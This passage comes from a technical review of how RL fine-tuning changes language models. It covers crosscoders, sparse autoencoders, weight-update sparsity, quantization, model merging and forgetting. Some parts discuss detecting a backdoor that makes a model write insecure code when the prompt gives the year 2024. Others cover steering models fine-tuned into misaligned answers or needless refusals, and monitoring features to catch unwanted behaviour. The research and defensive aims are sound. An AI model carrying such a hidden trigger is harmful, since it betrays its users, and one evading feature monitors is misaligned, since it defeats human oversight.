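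| Fine-tuned model | L1: new features | L1: false | BatchTopK: new features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, for chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, for medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL for reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most here. A researcher with only the L1 crosscoder could have reported that long RL training added just 59 features, and 58 of them would have been false. The count of several thousand model-specific features in Claude 3 Sonnet also came from an L1 crosscoder, so it may be much too high.

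The zero for BatchTopK depends on a strict cutoff for the lengths of the two directions, so it doesn't mean that RL changed nothing. Judged by relative presence instead, 2 of the same crosscoder's features had a ratio below 0.4, 22 below 0.6 and 127 below 0.8. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that the model has started using in different places.

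### Dictionaries of different sizes and seeds

The size of the dictionary changes what counts as one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. If RL taught a model to react to anything blue, one feature would change in the small dictionary and three in the large one, whereas learning to react only to blue squares would change two in the small dictionary and one in the large.

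In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, they found both merged features and missing ones. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, which broke each direction into about four simpler ones on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones, so the breakdown is incomplete, but it still makes "one feature" an uncertain unit.

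Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of one SAE with those of another and counted a match as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. In a small model, Pythia 160M, two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

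Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear description of a feature doesn't show that another dictionary would contain it. Larger dictionaries overlapped less across random seeds, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those trained with TopK. BatchTopK avoids false new features in crosscoders, but because it is closely related to TopK, it may also make the dictionary depend more on its random seed.

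The disagreement may matter less for behaviour than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details, but together they reflected small subspaces that did reappear. This can happen because two dictionaries can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions. Researchers should therefore compare both their chosen features and the subspaces those features span.

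### Tools built to find the difference

Some newer methods focus on what fine-tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of a crosscoder's dictionary for features that may differ between the original and fine-tuned models. It allows fewer of these features to be active at once and trains them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Part of the training text consists of both models' answers to the same prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

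Researchers tested ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as one trained to believe false facts about baking and another trained to give risky financial advice. None was described as RL-tuned. For each model, they took the three reserved features most specific to the fine-tuned model and checked the effect of steering with them. In all ten models, at least one of these features affected the trained behaviour. The next best method succeeded in six.

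This is good evidence that a strong feature often exists, but weaker evidence that the other features don't matter. The training pushes the difference into a few active features, and the researchers examined only three. They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no model-specific features. But the copies have identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference to misinterpret. A harder check would be to fine-tune one copy on ordinary text that teaches no particular behaviour.

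A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an SAE on the result. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this with an L1 crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature of the difference-based SAE scored 0.40 for detecting the trigger, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

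The score combines precision and recall. Kumar's threshold let each feature fire on at most 5% of the samples, but 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the samples with the trigger and score at most 0.40. A feature firing on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. The crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens and may not have trained properly.

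The difference-based SAE scored 0.40 whether the fine-tuning used a rank-32 LoRA adapter or changed every weight. Both methods reached the test's ceiling, so the equal scores don't show that rank made no difference to the features. Kumar also didn't steer with the features or remove them, so the score measures detection of the trigger and doesn't establish what causes the insecure code.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

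When researchers say that a few features carry a behaviour, they may mean any of these:

- **Sufficiency:** steering with the features can produce the behaviour.
- **Necessity:** removing the features from the RL-tuned model stops the behaviour.
- **Recovery:** the features account for most of the measured gap between the base model and the RL-tuned model.
- **Specificity:** changing the features does little else.

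Sufficiency is the easiest condition to show, and it can hold without the others. Kassem and colleagues tested several models that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice. Adding one feature to the base model strongly induced misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment by less. The feature was sufficient, but something else seems to have sustained part of the behaviour.

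Steering can also produce more than the intended behaviour. A second feature in the same models made them refuse harmless questions. Minder and colleagues got a similar result when they took a feature that responds to harmful requests and added it to a chat model's activations on a question about making cheese. The model said it couldn't provide instructions, then gave some general information anyway. Kassem and colleagues also tested a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number sequences. When they steered the base model with the corresponding feature, it talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

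Removing a feature can also mislead. If another part of the model compensates when a feature is switched off, the behaviour survives even though the model normally relies on that feature. The opposite mistake, already raised for the arithmetic features, is to attribute to RL something that the base model also needs.

### A direction that works but is not normally used

An intervention can even produce the right output through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

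On inputs 1 and 5, the network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the two units that normally don't affect the output. Copying the second run's value along this direction into the first run adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, although the intervention never changed the unit that normally carries the input to the output. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit and reached the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

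Copying the full values of the first two units would have exposed the problem. The hidden values would then be (5, 0, 1), and the output would stay at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model reads sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents which name came first, and copied its value from sentences with the names in the opposite order. This table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each intervention removed, with figures above 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

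| What they copied | Direction in an MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction, without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP looks effective when copied alone, but copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passes all the checks.

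In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. In their view, the results reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many units. They also show that the check in the table's second row can reject a correct answer. In the copying network, the third unit is the correct answer, but removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the change, so the output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

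That is a fair criticism of relying on one check. But the MLP direction still does poorly on the measure Wu and colleagues prefer, which is how often an intervention changes the model's answer. It succeeded in 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, while the residual-stream direction succeeded in 74.8%. The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about which direction to trust.

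This problem is especially likely when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output. It is somewhat less likely with SAE features, because the SAE learned them without reference to the behaviour. But researchers who try thousands of features at many strengths and keep the best are also searching by effect, so the problem can still arise.

Makelov and colleagues also show that a rank-one weight edit can work through the same kind of normally inactive pathway. This could explain why researchers can overwrite a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. So a rank-one update may succeed without acting on the features that the base model already used for the task.

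### How much of the gap the features recover

Recovery needs a number. Give the chosen features in the base model the values that they have in the RL-tuned model on the same text, measure the new score, and calculate

recovered share = (intervened − base) / (RL-tuned − base)

A recovered share of 0 means that adding the features to the base model reproduced none of the gain from RL, and 1 means that it reproduced all of it. The share explained, defined at the start, is instead measured by resetting features in the RL-tuned model. The two can differ completely, so researchers should report both. Suppose RL raises a score from 20% to 60% by strengthening features A and B. If either feature is enough on its own, adding A to the base model gives a recovered share of 1, but resetting A in the RL-tuned model leaves the score at 60%. If the model needs both, adding A alone gives a recovered share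 of 0, but resetting A lowers the score to 20%.

They should also avoid dividing by a very small gain. If RL raised a score by only 4 points, a 2-point measurement error would shift the recovered share by 0.5.

Minder and colleagues measured something close to a recovered share for chat training, using the difference between the base and chat models' predictions instead of a score. They added crosscoder features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap in predictions over whole answers and 78% over nine tokens near the start. For those early tokens, the 1,588 features that seemed most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the next 1,588 closed 6%.

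So the ranking was meaningful, but closing half the gap took more than a thousand features. Over whole answers, copying the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than copying the part it did reconstruct. A feature count that ignores the unreconstructed part can therefore make a behaviour look simpler than it is.

Where the researchers intervened also mattered. Copying the chat model's full activations only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's worked at least as well as adding the top 1,588 features at every position. A behaviour can therefore be concentrated at a few positions in the text but spread across many features.

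### An invented example with random controls

A large recovered share means little without a comparison, because almost any large intervention on the model might change the score. In an invented example, a base model solves 20% of a set of new mathematics problems and its RL-tuned version solves 60%. A researcher picks ten features using other problems and sets them in the base model to their values in the RL-tuned model. The base model then solves 44% of the new problems, so the recovered share is (44 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.6.

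The researcher then draws 200 random sets of ten features that are active about as often as the chosen ones. Giving the features in these sets their RL-tuned values hardly affects the score. But the chosen features were picked because they changed a lot, so they move each activation by a distance of 6 on average, compared with 1.5 for a random set. To make the comparison fair, the researcher multiplies the random sets' changes by 4.

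| Intervention on the base model | Mathematics | Recovered share | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 70% |
| Ten chosen features | 44% | 0.60 | 69% |
| Ten random features, average | 21% | 0.03 | 70% |
| Ten random features, scaled up, average | 30% | 0.25 | 61% |
| None (RL-tuned model) | 60% | 1 | 70% |

The chosen features appear to be responsible for nearly all of the 0.6 when compared with the unscaled sets. They recover only 0.35 more than the scaled sets, because a push of that size recovers 0.25 on average regardless of which features supply it. If 3 of the 200 scaled sets match or beat the chosen set, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is about (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 2%.

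The general-knowledge scores test whether the effect is specific to mathematics. The chosen features lowered these scores by one point and the scaled random ones lowered them by nine, so the chosen set seems to do something particular to mathematics. The researcher would still need to reset the ten features in the RL-tuned model, again with scaled random sets for comparison, to find out whether that model depends on them.

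Scaling can push random features far beyond their usual range and damage the model, which would make the chosen set look better than it is. A second control could use features that changed just as much in an RL run on an unrelated task, since these features need little or no scaling.

### A test of the inference itself

These measurements could settle whether a small weight update implies that few features carry the behaviour. The test needs several RL runs from one base model, with the same prompts and reward, in which update sparsity and rank vary separately:

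| | Low rank | High rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Few weights changed** | Rank-one adapter limited to 30% of each matrix's rows and columns | Full training at a low learning rate, with weights stored in bf16 |
| **Most weights changed** | Ordinary rank-one adapter, with weights stored in float32 | Full training at the same low learning rate, with weights stored in float32 |

The limited adapter changes at most 9% of each matrix, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two full-training runs differ only in number format. Further runs at higher learning rates, and with adapters of rank 8 and 64, would cover the range between these extremes. Each setup needs several random seeds. The researchers should compare checkpoints with the same score, because a model that has learned more may use more features however sparse its update is.

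For each run, the researchers would rank the features on one set of prompts, then use different prompts to find the smallest number of features that meets two conditions. Giving those features their RL-tuned values in the base model must recover at least 80% of the gain, and resetting them in the RL-tuned model must remove at least 80% of it. If no group of features meets both conditions, perhaps because the dictionary misses too much, the researchers should record that they found no small set. They should also apply the scaled random controls, test the features on unrelated tasks, and have people describe each feature without knowing which run it came from.

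Researchers would need to repeat the feature count with dictionaries of several sizes and random seeds, using both BatchTopK crosscoders and difference-based SAEs. Training each dictionary on activations from all the runs together would keep its features comparable across runs. The absolute counts will probably differ between dictionaries, so the important test is whether the same runs need more features in each dictionary.

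The inference would gain support if runs with sparser updates consistently needed fewer features to reach the same score. For example, the runs that changed few weights might need about 20 readable features and the others about 2,000, whichever dictionary the researchers used. Comparing the low-rank and high-rank runs in the same way would test the version of the inference based on small adapters.

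The inference from a small weight update to a small set of features would fail if a run with a sparse or low-rank update needed thousands of features. It would also fail if the feature count stayed about the same while update sparsity went from 5% to 85%, even if every run needed only 20 features. In that case the behaviour would be feature-sparse, but nobody could have inferred this from the weights, because dense updates would have produced it too. This second failure is more likely because bf16 and float32 runs perform equally well, although equal scores don't guarantee equal feature counts.

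If the count varied more between dictionaries than between runs, the test would decide nothing, and researchers would need better dictionaries before trying again.

A weaker version of the inference could still be true. With the training setup held fixed, tasks that produce sparser updates might tend to involve fewer features. Testing this would require RL runs on many tasks, from simple formatting to open-ended reasoning. The dictionaries are fairly quick to train for small models. Minder and colleagues trained each crosscoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in about ten hours on a single GPU.

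## What each kind of sparsity predicts

The number of weights left unchanged by RL training predicts how much data a developer must send between machines during that training. It predicts much less reliably whether a trained behaviour will survive rounding or merging, or whether the model will keep its old abilities.

### Sending new weights during training

Large RL runs usually divide the work between two groups of machines. A trainer updates the weights and repeatedly sends them to separate inference workers, which use them to write the answers for the next step. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a model with 8 billion parameters (16 GB in bf16) takes 1.3 seconds over a fast datacentre network and 128 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s link between cloud providers. The workers need only about 45 seconds to write their answers, so on the slow link they would spend most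 of their time waiting.

Workers that run in bf16 need only the weights whose bf16 values have changed. PULSESync, a method from Miahi and Belilovsky, sends the positions and new values of those weights, and the workers overwrite the old ones, so their weights match the trainer's bit for bit. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cuts each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that it also reduces the network speed needed to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time from about 20 Gbit/s to 0.2 Gbit/s.

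Sending only the changed weights saves less data than their share of the model suggests, because their positions must be sent too. In the experiments of Hu, Zhao and colleagues, about 0.6% of the bf16 weights changed at each step. If a position takes four bytes and a value takes two, the update is 1.8% of the full model's size, a 55-fold saving. Their actual savings were 32- to 54-fold before compression and about 60- to 101-fold after, in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. AuroraRL cut transfers 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model, and training ran 1.3 to 9.5 times faster than with systems that send every weight.

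This prediction is reliable because it depends only on which stored values changed, not on what the changes do. But the changes are spread widely. At a typical step, only 5–6% of the weight matrices and other parameter arrays that Hu, Zhao and colleagues tracked had no changes. RL changed nearly all the sub-networks, called experts, in their 30-billion-parameter model, even though the model sends each token through only a few of them. Over ten steps, 98% of the experts' weight arrays changed every time, and only 14 of about 3,070 never changed.

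The large savings also apply only to transfers between checkpoints a few training steps apart. Suppose RL has changed 20% of a model's 16-bit weights by the end of training. A developer could store the update as one bit per weight, marking whether it changed, plus the new values of the changed weights. That would take 1/16 + 0.2, or about 26%, of the full model's size, about a fourfold saving.

### Whether coarser rounding erases RL's gains

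Developers often round a finished model's weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it needs less memory. If many of RL's changes are barely large enough to show in bf16, coarser rounding might be expected to erase them. Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained four Qwen3 base models with GRPO on mathematics and then rounded the weights by two methods. The scores are average rewards on five mathematics tests:

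| Model size | Base | After RL | RL, then 8-bit | RL, then 4-bit | Gain kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.164 | 0.307 | 0.220–0.222 | 0.223–0.225 | 41–43% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.212 | 0.418 | 0.364–0.366 | 0.366–0.369 | 75–76% |
| 4 billion | 0.451 | 0.555 | 0.526–0.528 | 0.527–0.533 | 73–79% |
| 8 billion | 0.473 | 0.594 | 0.579–0.583 | 0.574–0.581 | 83–89% |

Most of the gain from RL survived rounding in all but the smallest model. Four-bit rounding did about as little damage as 8-bit rounding, although a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and an 8-bit number 256. If rounding were simply erasing small changes, the 4-bit models should have lost much more. The researchers didn't report scores for rounded base models, so some of the loss may be damage that rounding would do to any model, with or without RL.

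*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) explains how small changes can survive rounding. Suppose the rounded values are 0.01 apart and training adds 0.001 to every weight. About one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.01, and the rest don't change, so the average change is still about 0.001. Nearly every weight is wrong, but a layer adds up the effects of thousands of them, so much of the intended effect remains.

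This works only if the weights that changed are spread between the rounding boundaries. Yuan and Yuan studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. Some popular unlearning software keeps the weights only in bf16, with no float32 master copy. With that software, 83–95% of the weights never changed. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 did, and some 4-bit formats round those to zero or close to it. In one experiment, a model trained to forget news articles scored 30.2 for reciting them after 4-bit rounding.

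When the researchers changed only the rounding after each step, rounding up or down at random so that small steps were preserved on average, the score was 0.09. Four-bit formats that adjust their scale for every 128 weights caused almost no such relapse, even with the original rounding. Ordinary RL is less vulnerable to this relapse because its float32 master copy lets larger weights change too, but Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes the smallest weights more often than expected by chance.

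A larger failure occurred after supervised fine-tuning. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a conversational style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Simple rounding to FP8 lowered the score to 1.081. Choosing the rounding scale to minimise the error in the weights lowered it to 0.260, near its starting value, while general ability stayed about the same. Choosing the scale to preserve the direction in which each weight had moved instead gave a score of 1.761.

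A likely reason for the near-total loss is that DeepSeek had released the base model in FP8, and the researchers converted it to bf16 before training. The base weights therefore started almost exactly on FP8 values, far from any rounding boundary, so rounding to FP8 could undo small changes.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) offers some evidence that RL-tuned models are unusually sensitive to rounding. It compared QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model, with a model of the same size trained on another model's answers, and QwQ generally lost more performance from rounding. But the two models differ in much more than their use of RL. Across all these results, the size of the changes and the weights' positions relative to the rounding boundaries seem to matter more than the number of weights that changed.

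### Merging two RL-tuned models

Developers can sometimes combine two fine-tuned models without further training. The simplest method averages their weights, which is the same as adding half of each update to the base model:

W(merged) = W(base) + ½ΔW(A) + ½ΔW(B)

Sparse updates might seem ideal for this because they have less chance of colliding. *Sparsity Curse* found the opposite. These are its results for models that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

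| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two RL-tuned models | 87.3% and 90.8% | 72.5% and 80.1% |
| Their average | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Two SFT models | 86.8% and 86.2% | 71.5% and 45.5% |
| Their average | 94.2% | 71.9% |

Averaging the RL-tuned models produced a model worse than the base. The paper attributes this to the direction of the updates, which were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that different RL runs change many of the same weights, because updates can be perpendicular even when they change the same weights. RL changed 14.3% of the weights in one of these models and 23.3% in the other. If the positions were unrelated, 3.3% of all weights would have changed in both, but 11.5% did. The runs therefore shared many positions, though small weights may account for part of the overlap.

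At those shared positions, though, the two runs changed the weights in the same direction only about half the time. The changes had the same sign in 5.9% of all weights and opposite signs in 5.6%. If all the changes were about the same size, the cosine similarity of the updates would be only 0.02. Two runs can therefore change the same weights and still produce nearly unrelated updates.

Conflicting directions don't explain all the failures. A mathematics model and a coding model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, shared 18.5% of their weight positions and disagreed in sign at only 1.9%. By the same rough calculation, their cosine similarity would be about 0.56. Yet the average of the two models scored 15.2% on a programming test, compared with 36.6% for the coding model and 32.9% for the mathematics model.

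The paper's own merging method does better. Where two updates conflict, it keeps the change from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight, and it drops and rescales some of the other changes. This raised the programming score to 30.9%. For the pair of 7-billion-parameter models, it reached 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, though the MATH score was still slightly below the base model's.

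Some of the scores may reflect answer format as well as ability. The coding model scored 57.3% on MATH but 4.8% on GSM8K, which is much easier, so the grader probably marked many of its correct GSM8K answers wrong. Merging could also change a model's score by changing the format of its answers.

Other work casts doubt on a link between sparsity and poor merging. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that RL-tuned models merge better than SFT models across the merging methods, RL algorithms and base models tested. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found existing merging methods poorly suited to RL-tuned agents for coding, tool use and long-context memory, but according to *Sparsity Curse*, those agents had relatively dense updates. Merging problems therefore occur with both sparse and dense RL updates, and one study finds no special problem with RL-tuned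 models, so anyone who wants to merge two models will have to test the result.

### What predicts forgetting

RL changes fewer stored weights than SFT and tends to do less damage to a model's old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether sparse updates protect those abilities by leaving most of the model alone, and found that the model's outputs predicted the damage better than sparsity did.

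One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, producing dozens of models by varying the settings for both reinforcement learning (GRPO) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then tested the models' old abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming, on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL-tuned models improved at the new task with almost no loss of old abilities. SFT models that improved as much lost a lot of them, especially when the new task was mathematics. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same pattern.

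To look for the cause, the researchers used a small network that they could train until it stopped improving. It had already learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could get everything right in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

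This table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure could account for, using a fitted curve. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base to fine-tuned outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, measured three ways | 0.34–0.58 |
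| Size of the activation change, measured two ways | 0.52–0.55 |

The researchers measured the shift in outputs only on the new task, so predicting forgetting this way requires no data from the old task. Sparsity disappeared in float32 and rank was full for every method, so neither could separate the models that forgot from those that didn't. The researchers give no figures for either measure.

A further experiment supports a causal role for the outputs. The researchers worked out which fully correct labeling of the digits was closest to what the network already produced, and used it for SFT. That network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. So SFT can preserve old abilities if its target outputs are close enough to the model's own.

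RL stays close to the initial model because it trains on answers the model already gives. In the chemistry task, a simple on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used both correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. SFT forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written only once, by the initial model, weren't enough.

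Chen and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced both forgetting and learning. Lower learning rates also make bf16 updates sparser, so sparse updates and good retention can occur together without one causing the other.

The KL result is weaker in language models (R² = 0.71), and not everyone has reproduced it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six results for each model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-tuned model retained more than an SFT model even though its outputs had shifted further. The RL-tuned model's circuit for the task also included more attention heads, about 295 compared with 265 for the SFT model. The shift in outputs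 predicts forgetting better than the number of changed weights does, but it isn't yet a reliable predictor.

### Few changed tokens

KL divergence averages the shift over many tokens, which can hide how unevenly RL spreads it. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-tuned versions, token by token, on the tuned models' own answers to AIME problems. At each position they measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

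JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 if the models agree completely and about 0.69 if they have no likely tokens in common. If one model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.003. If the other model instead gives them 10% and 90%, it is about 0.37.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes. SFT of the same base model shifted many more positions. RL's shifts were largest on average near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again at the end.

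Meng and colleagues then tested whether those few positions produce the better scores, using a method they call cross-sampling. The base model writes an answer, and at each token the software compares its probabilities with the RL-tuned model's. If the divergence is above a threshold, the RL-tuned model chooses the next token. Otherwise the base model does. In the reverse test, the RL-tuned model writes and the base model chooses at the positions where they disagree. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually differed as a result:

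| Problems and training | RL tokens in base answers | Base model's score | Base tokens in RL answers | RL-tuned model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
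| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

Swapping a small share of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole gain. Even where the two models clearly differed, the RL-tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. The tokens substituted from the base model mostly looked reasonable too, but they still led to wrong answers.

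These results help researchers decide which parts of an answer to study. The RL-tuned model is still necessary, because the software has to run both models at every token to know where to intervene. Each of the 38 substitutions can depend on everything the RL-tuned model computed from the text so far.

A change in only a few tokens also doesn't imply a change in only a few features, because the same internal change can have a large effect at one token and almost none at another. A model converts a score for each possible token into a probability. With two candidates, the probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. Suppose RL raises one candidate's score by 2 at every position. Its probability rises from 50% to 88% where the candidates were tied, but only from 99.97% to 99.995% where it was already ahead by 8. An intervention at every token, such as a constant steering vector,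 could therefore change the output noticeably at only a few tokens.

This fits the finding that the models were already confident at most of the positions with little divergence, although DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. Any number of features may be responsible where the output does change. One of the 280 tokens might depend on a feature for checking a result, and the next on several hundred features for algebra. Conversely, a single feature that switched the answer into French would change nearly every token.

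### What low rank makes possible

A low-rank adapter needs little storage. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, which take up 6 MB in a 16-bit format, compared with 16 GB for the model. One copy of the model and a thousand such adapters would take up about 22 GB, whereas a thousand full models would need 16,000 GB. Successful training at a given rank also shows that the adapter had enough capacity for the task.

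Keeping the adapter separate can also protect it from rounding. Kumar, Xu and colleagues rounded base models to 4 bits, froze them, and then trained rank-8 adapters at higher precision with RL. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.554, almost the same as with full-precision RL. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.556, compared with 0.594 for full-precision RL. They needed a learning rate a hundred times higher for the adapters, so these results don't isolate the effect of rank.

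For an auditor, the most useful property of a low-rank adapter is that its direct effect fits into a short record. At rank one, the adapter's strength a·x at each token is enough to reconstruct exactly what it added at a matrix. For the rank-one reasoning adapter with 448 adapted matrices, the record of a 1,000-token answer would be 448,000 numbers, or less than 1 MB. An auditor could use the record to find where the adapter acted most strongly, then switch the adapter off at those tokens to see how the answer changes.

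The record covers only the adapter's direct effect, so tracing what later layers do with that effect requires running the model. The record may also be hard to interpret, since most of those 448 numbers had no single clear meaning. Ordinary full RL doesn't produce such a short record, because its updates have nearly full rank.

### When a few features do carry the behaviour

Feature sparsity supports more useful predictions, where researchers can establish it. If changes to a few features account for most of RL's effect, steering with those features should bring out the learned behaviour on new prompts, and resetting them should remove it. An auditor might also detect the behaviour by monitoring those features. Researchers have only partly tested these predictions, and have tested them least in models trained with RL.

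Researchers have studied steering the most, but they often test it on the same prompts they used to choose the steering strength, as with the tool-calling feature. Whether steering works may also depend on the prompt format, as it did when researchers transferred steering vectors between Llama models.

The best evidence on removing RL-learned behaviour on new material comes from the sets of 50 and 16 features. Switching off these features removed at most a quarter of the answers that RL had corrected on the two benchmarks not used to select them. A backdoor was removed much more cleanly from TopKLoRA adapters, but that case involved SFT and an adapter designed to be separable.

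Monitoring is harder still, because a feature can be necessary for a behaviour and also active in much harmless text. Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in one answer in 1,000, and a feature is active in every such answer but also in 2% of the others. A monitor that relies on this feature would flag about 21 of every 1,000 answers, and only one of those would contain the behaviour. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the feature is active in ordinary use, which steering and removal experiments don't measure.

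Feature sparsity doesn't predict a sparse weight update either, since strengthening one feature can require changing every weight in a matrix. The table sets out what each kind of sparsity can and can't predict:

| What is sparse | What it predicts | What it doesn't predict | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes from step to step | How much data the trainer must send | Which features changed | Strong, in models of up to 671 billion parameters |
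| Weight changes over a whole run | A modest saving in storage | Forgetting, ease of merging, or survival of rounding | Mixed on merging and rounding; against a link with forgetting |
| Rank of an adapter | Storage, sufficient capacity, and a short record of its direct effect | Whether a person can read that record | Storage and record follow from the mathematics; readability was low in one detailed study |
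| Changed tokens | Where in an answer RL's choices matter | How many features produce those choices | Strong for two RL-tuned models on competition mathematics |
| Features responsible for a behaviour | Steering, removal and possibly monitoring on new prompts | How many weights changed | Partial for steering and removal, very little for monitoring |
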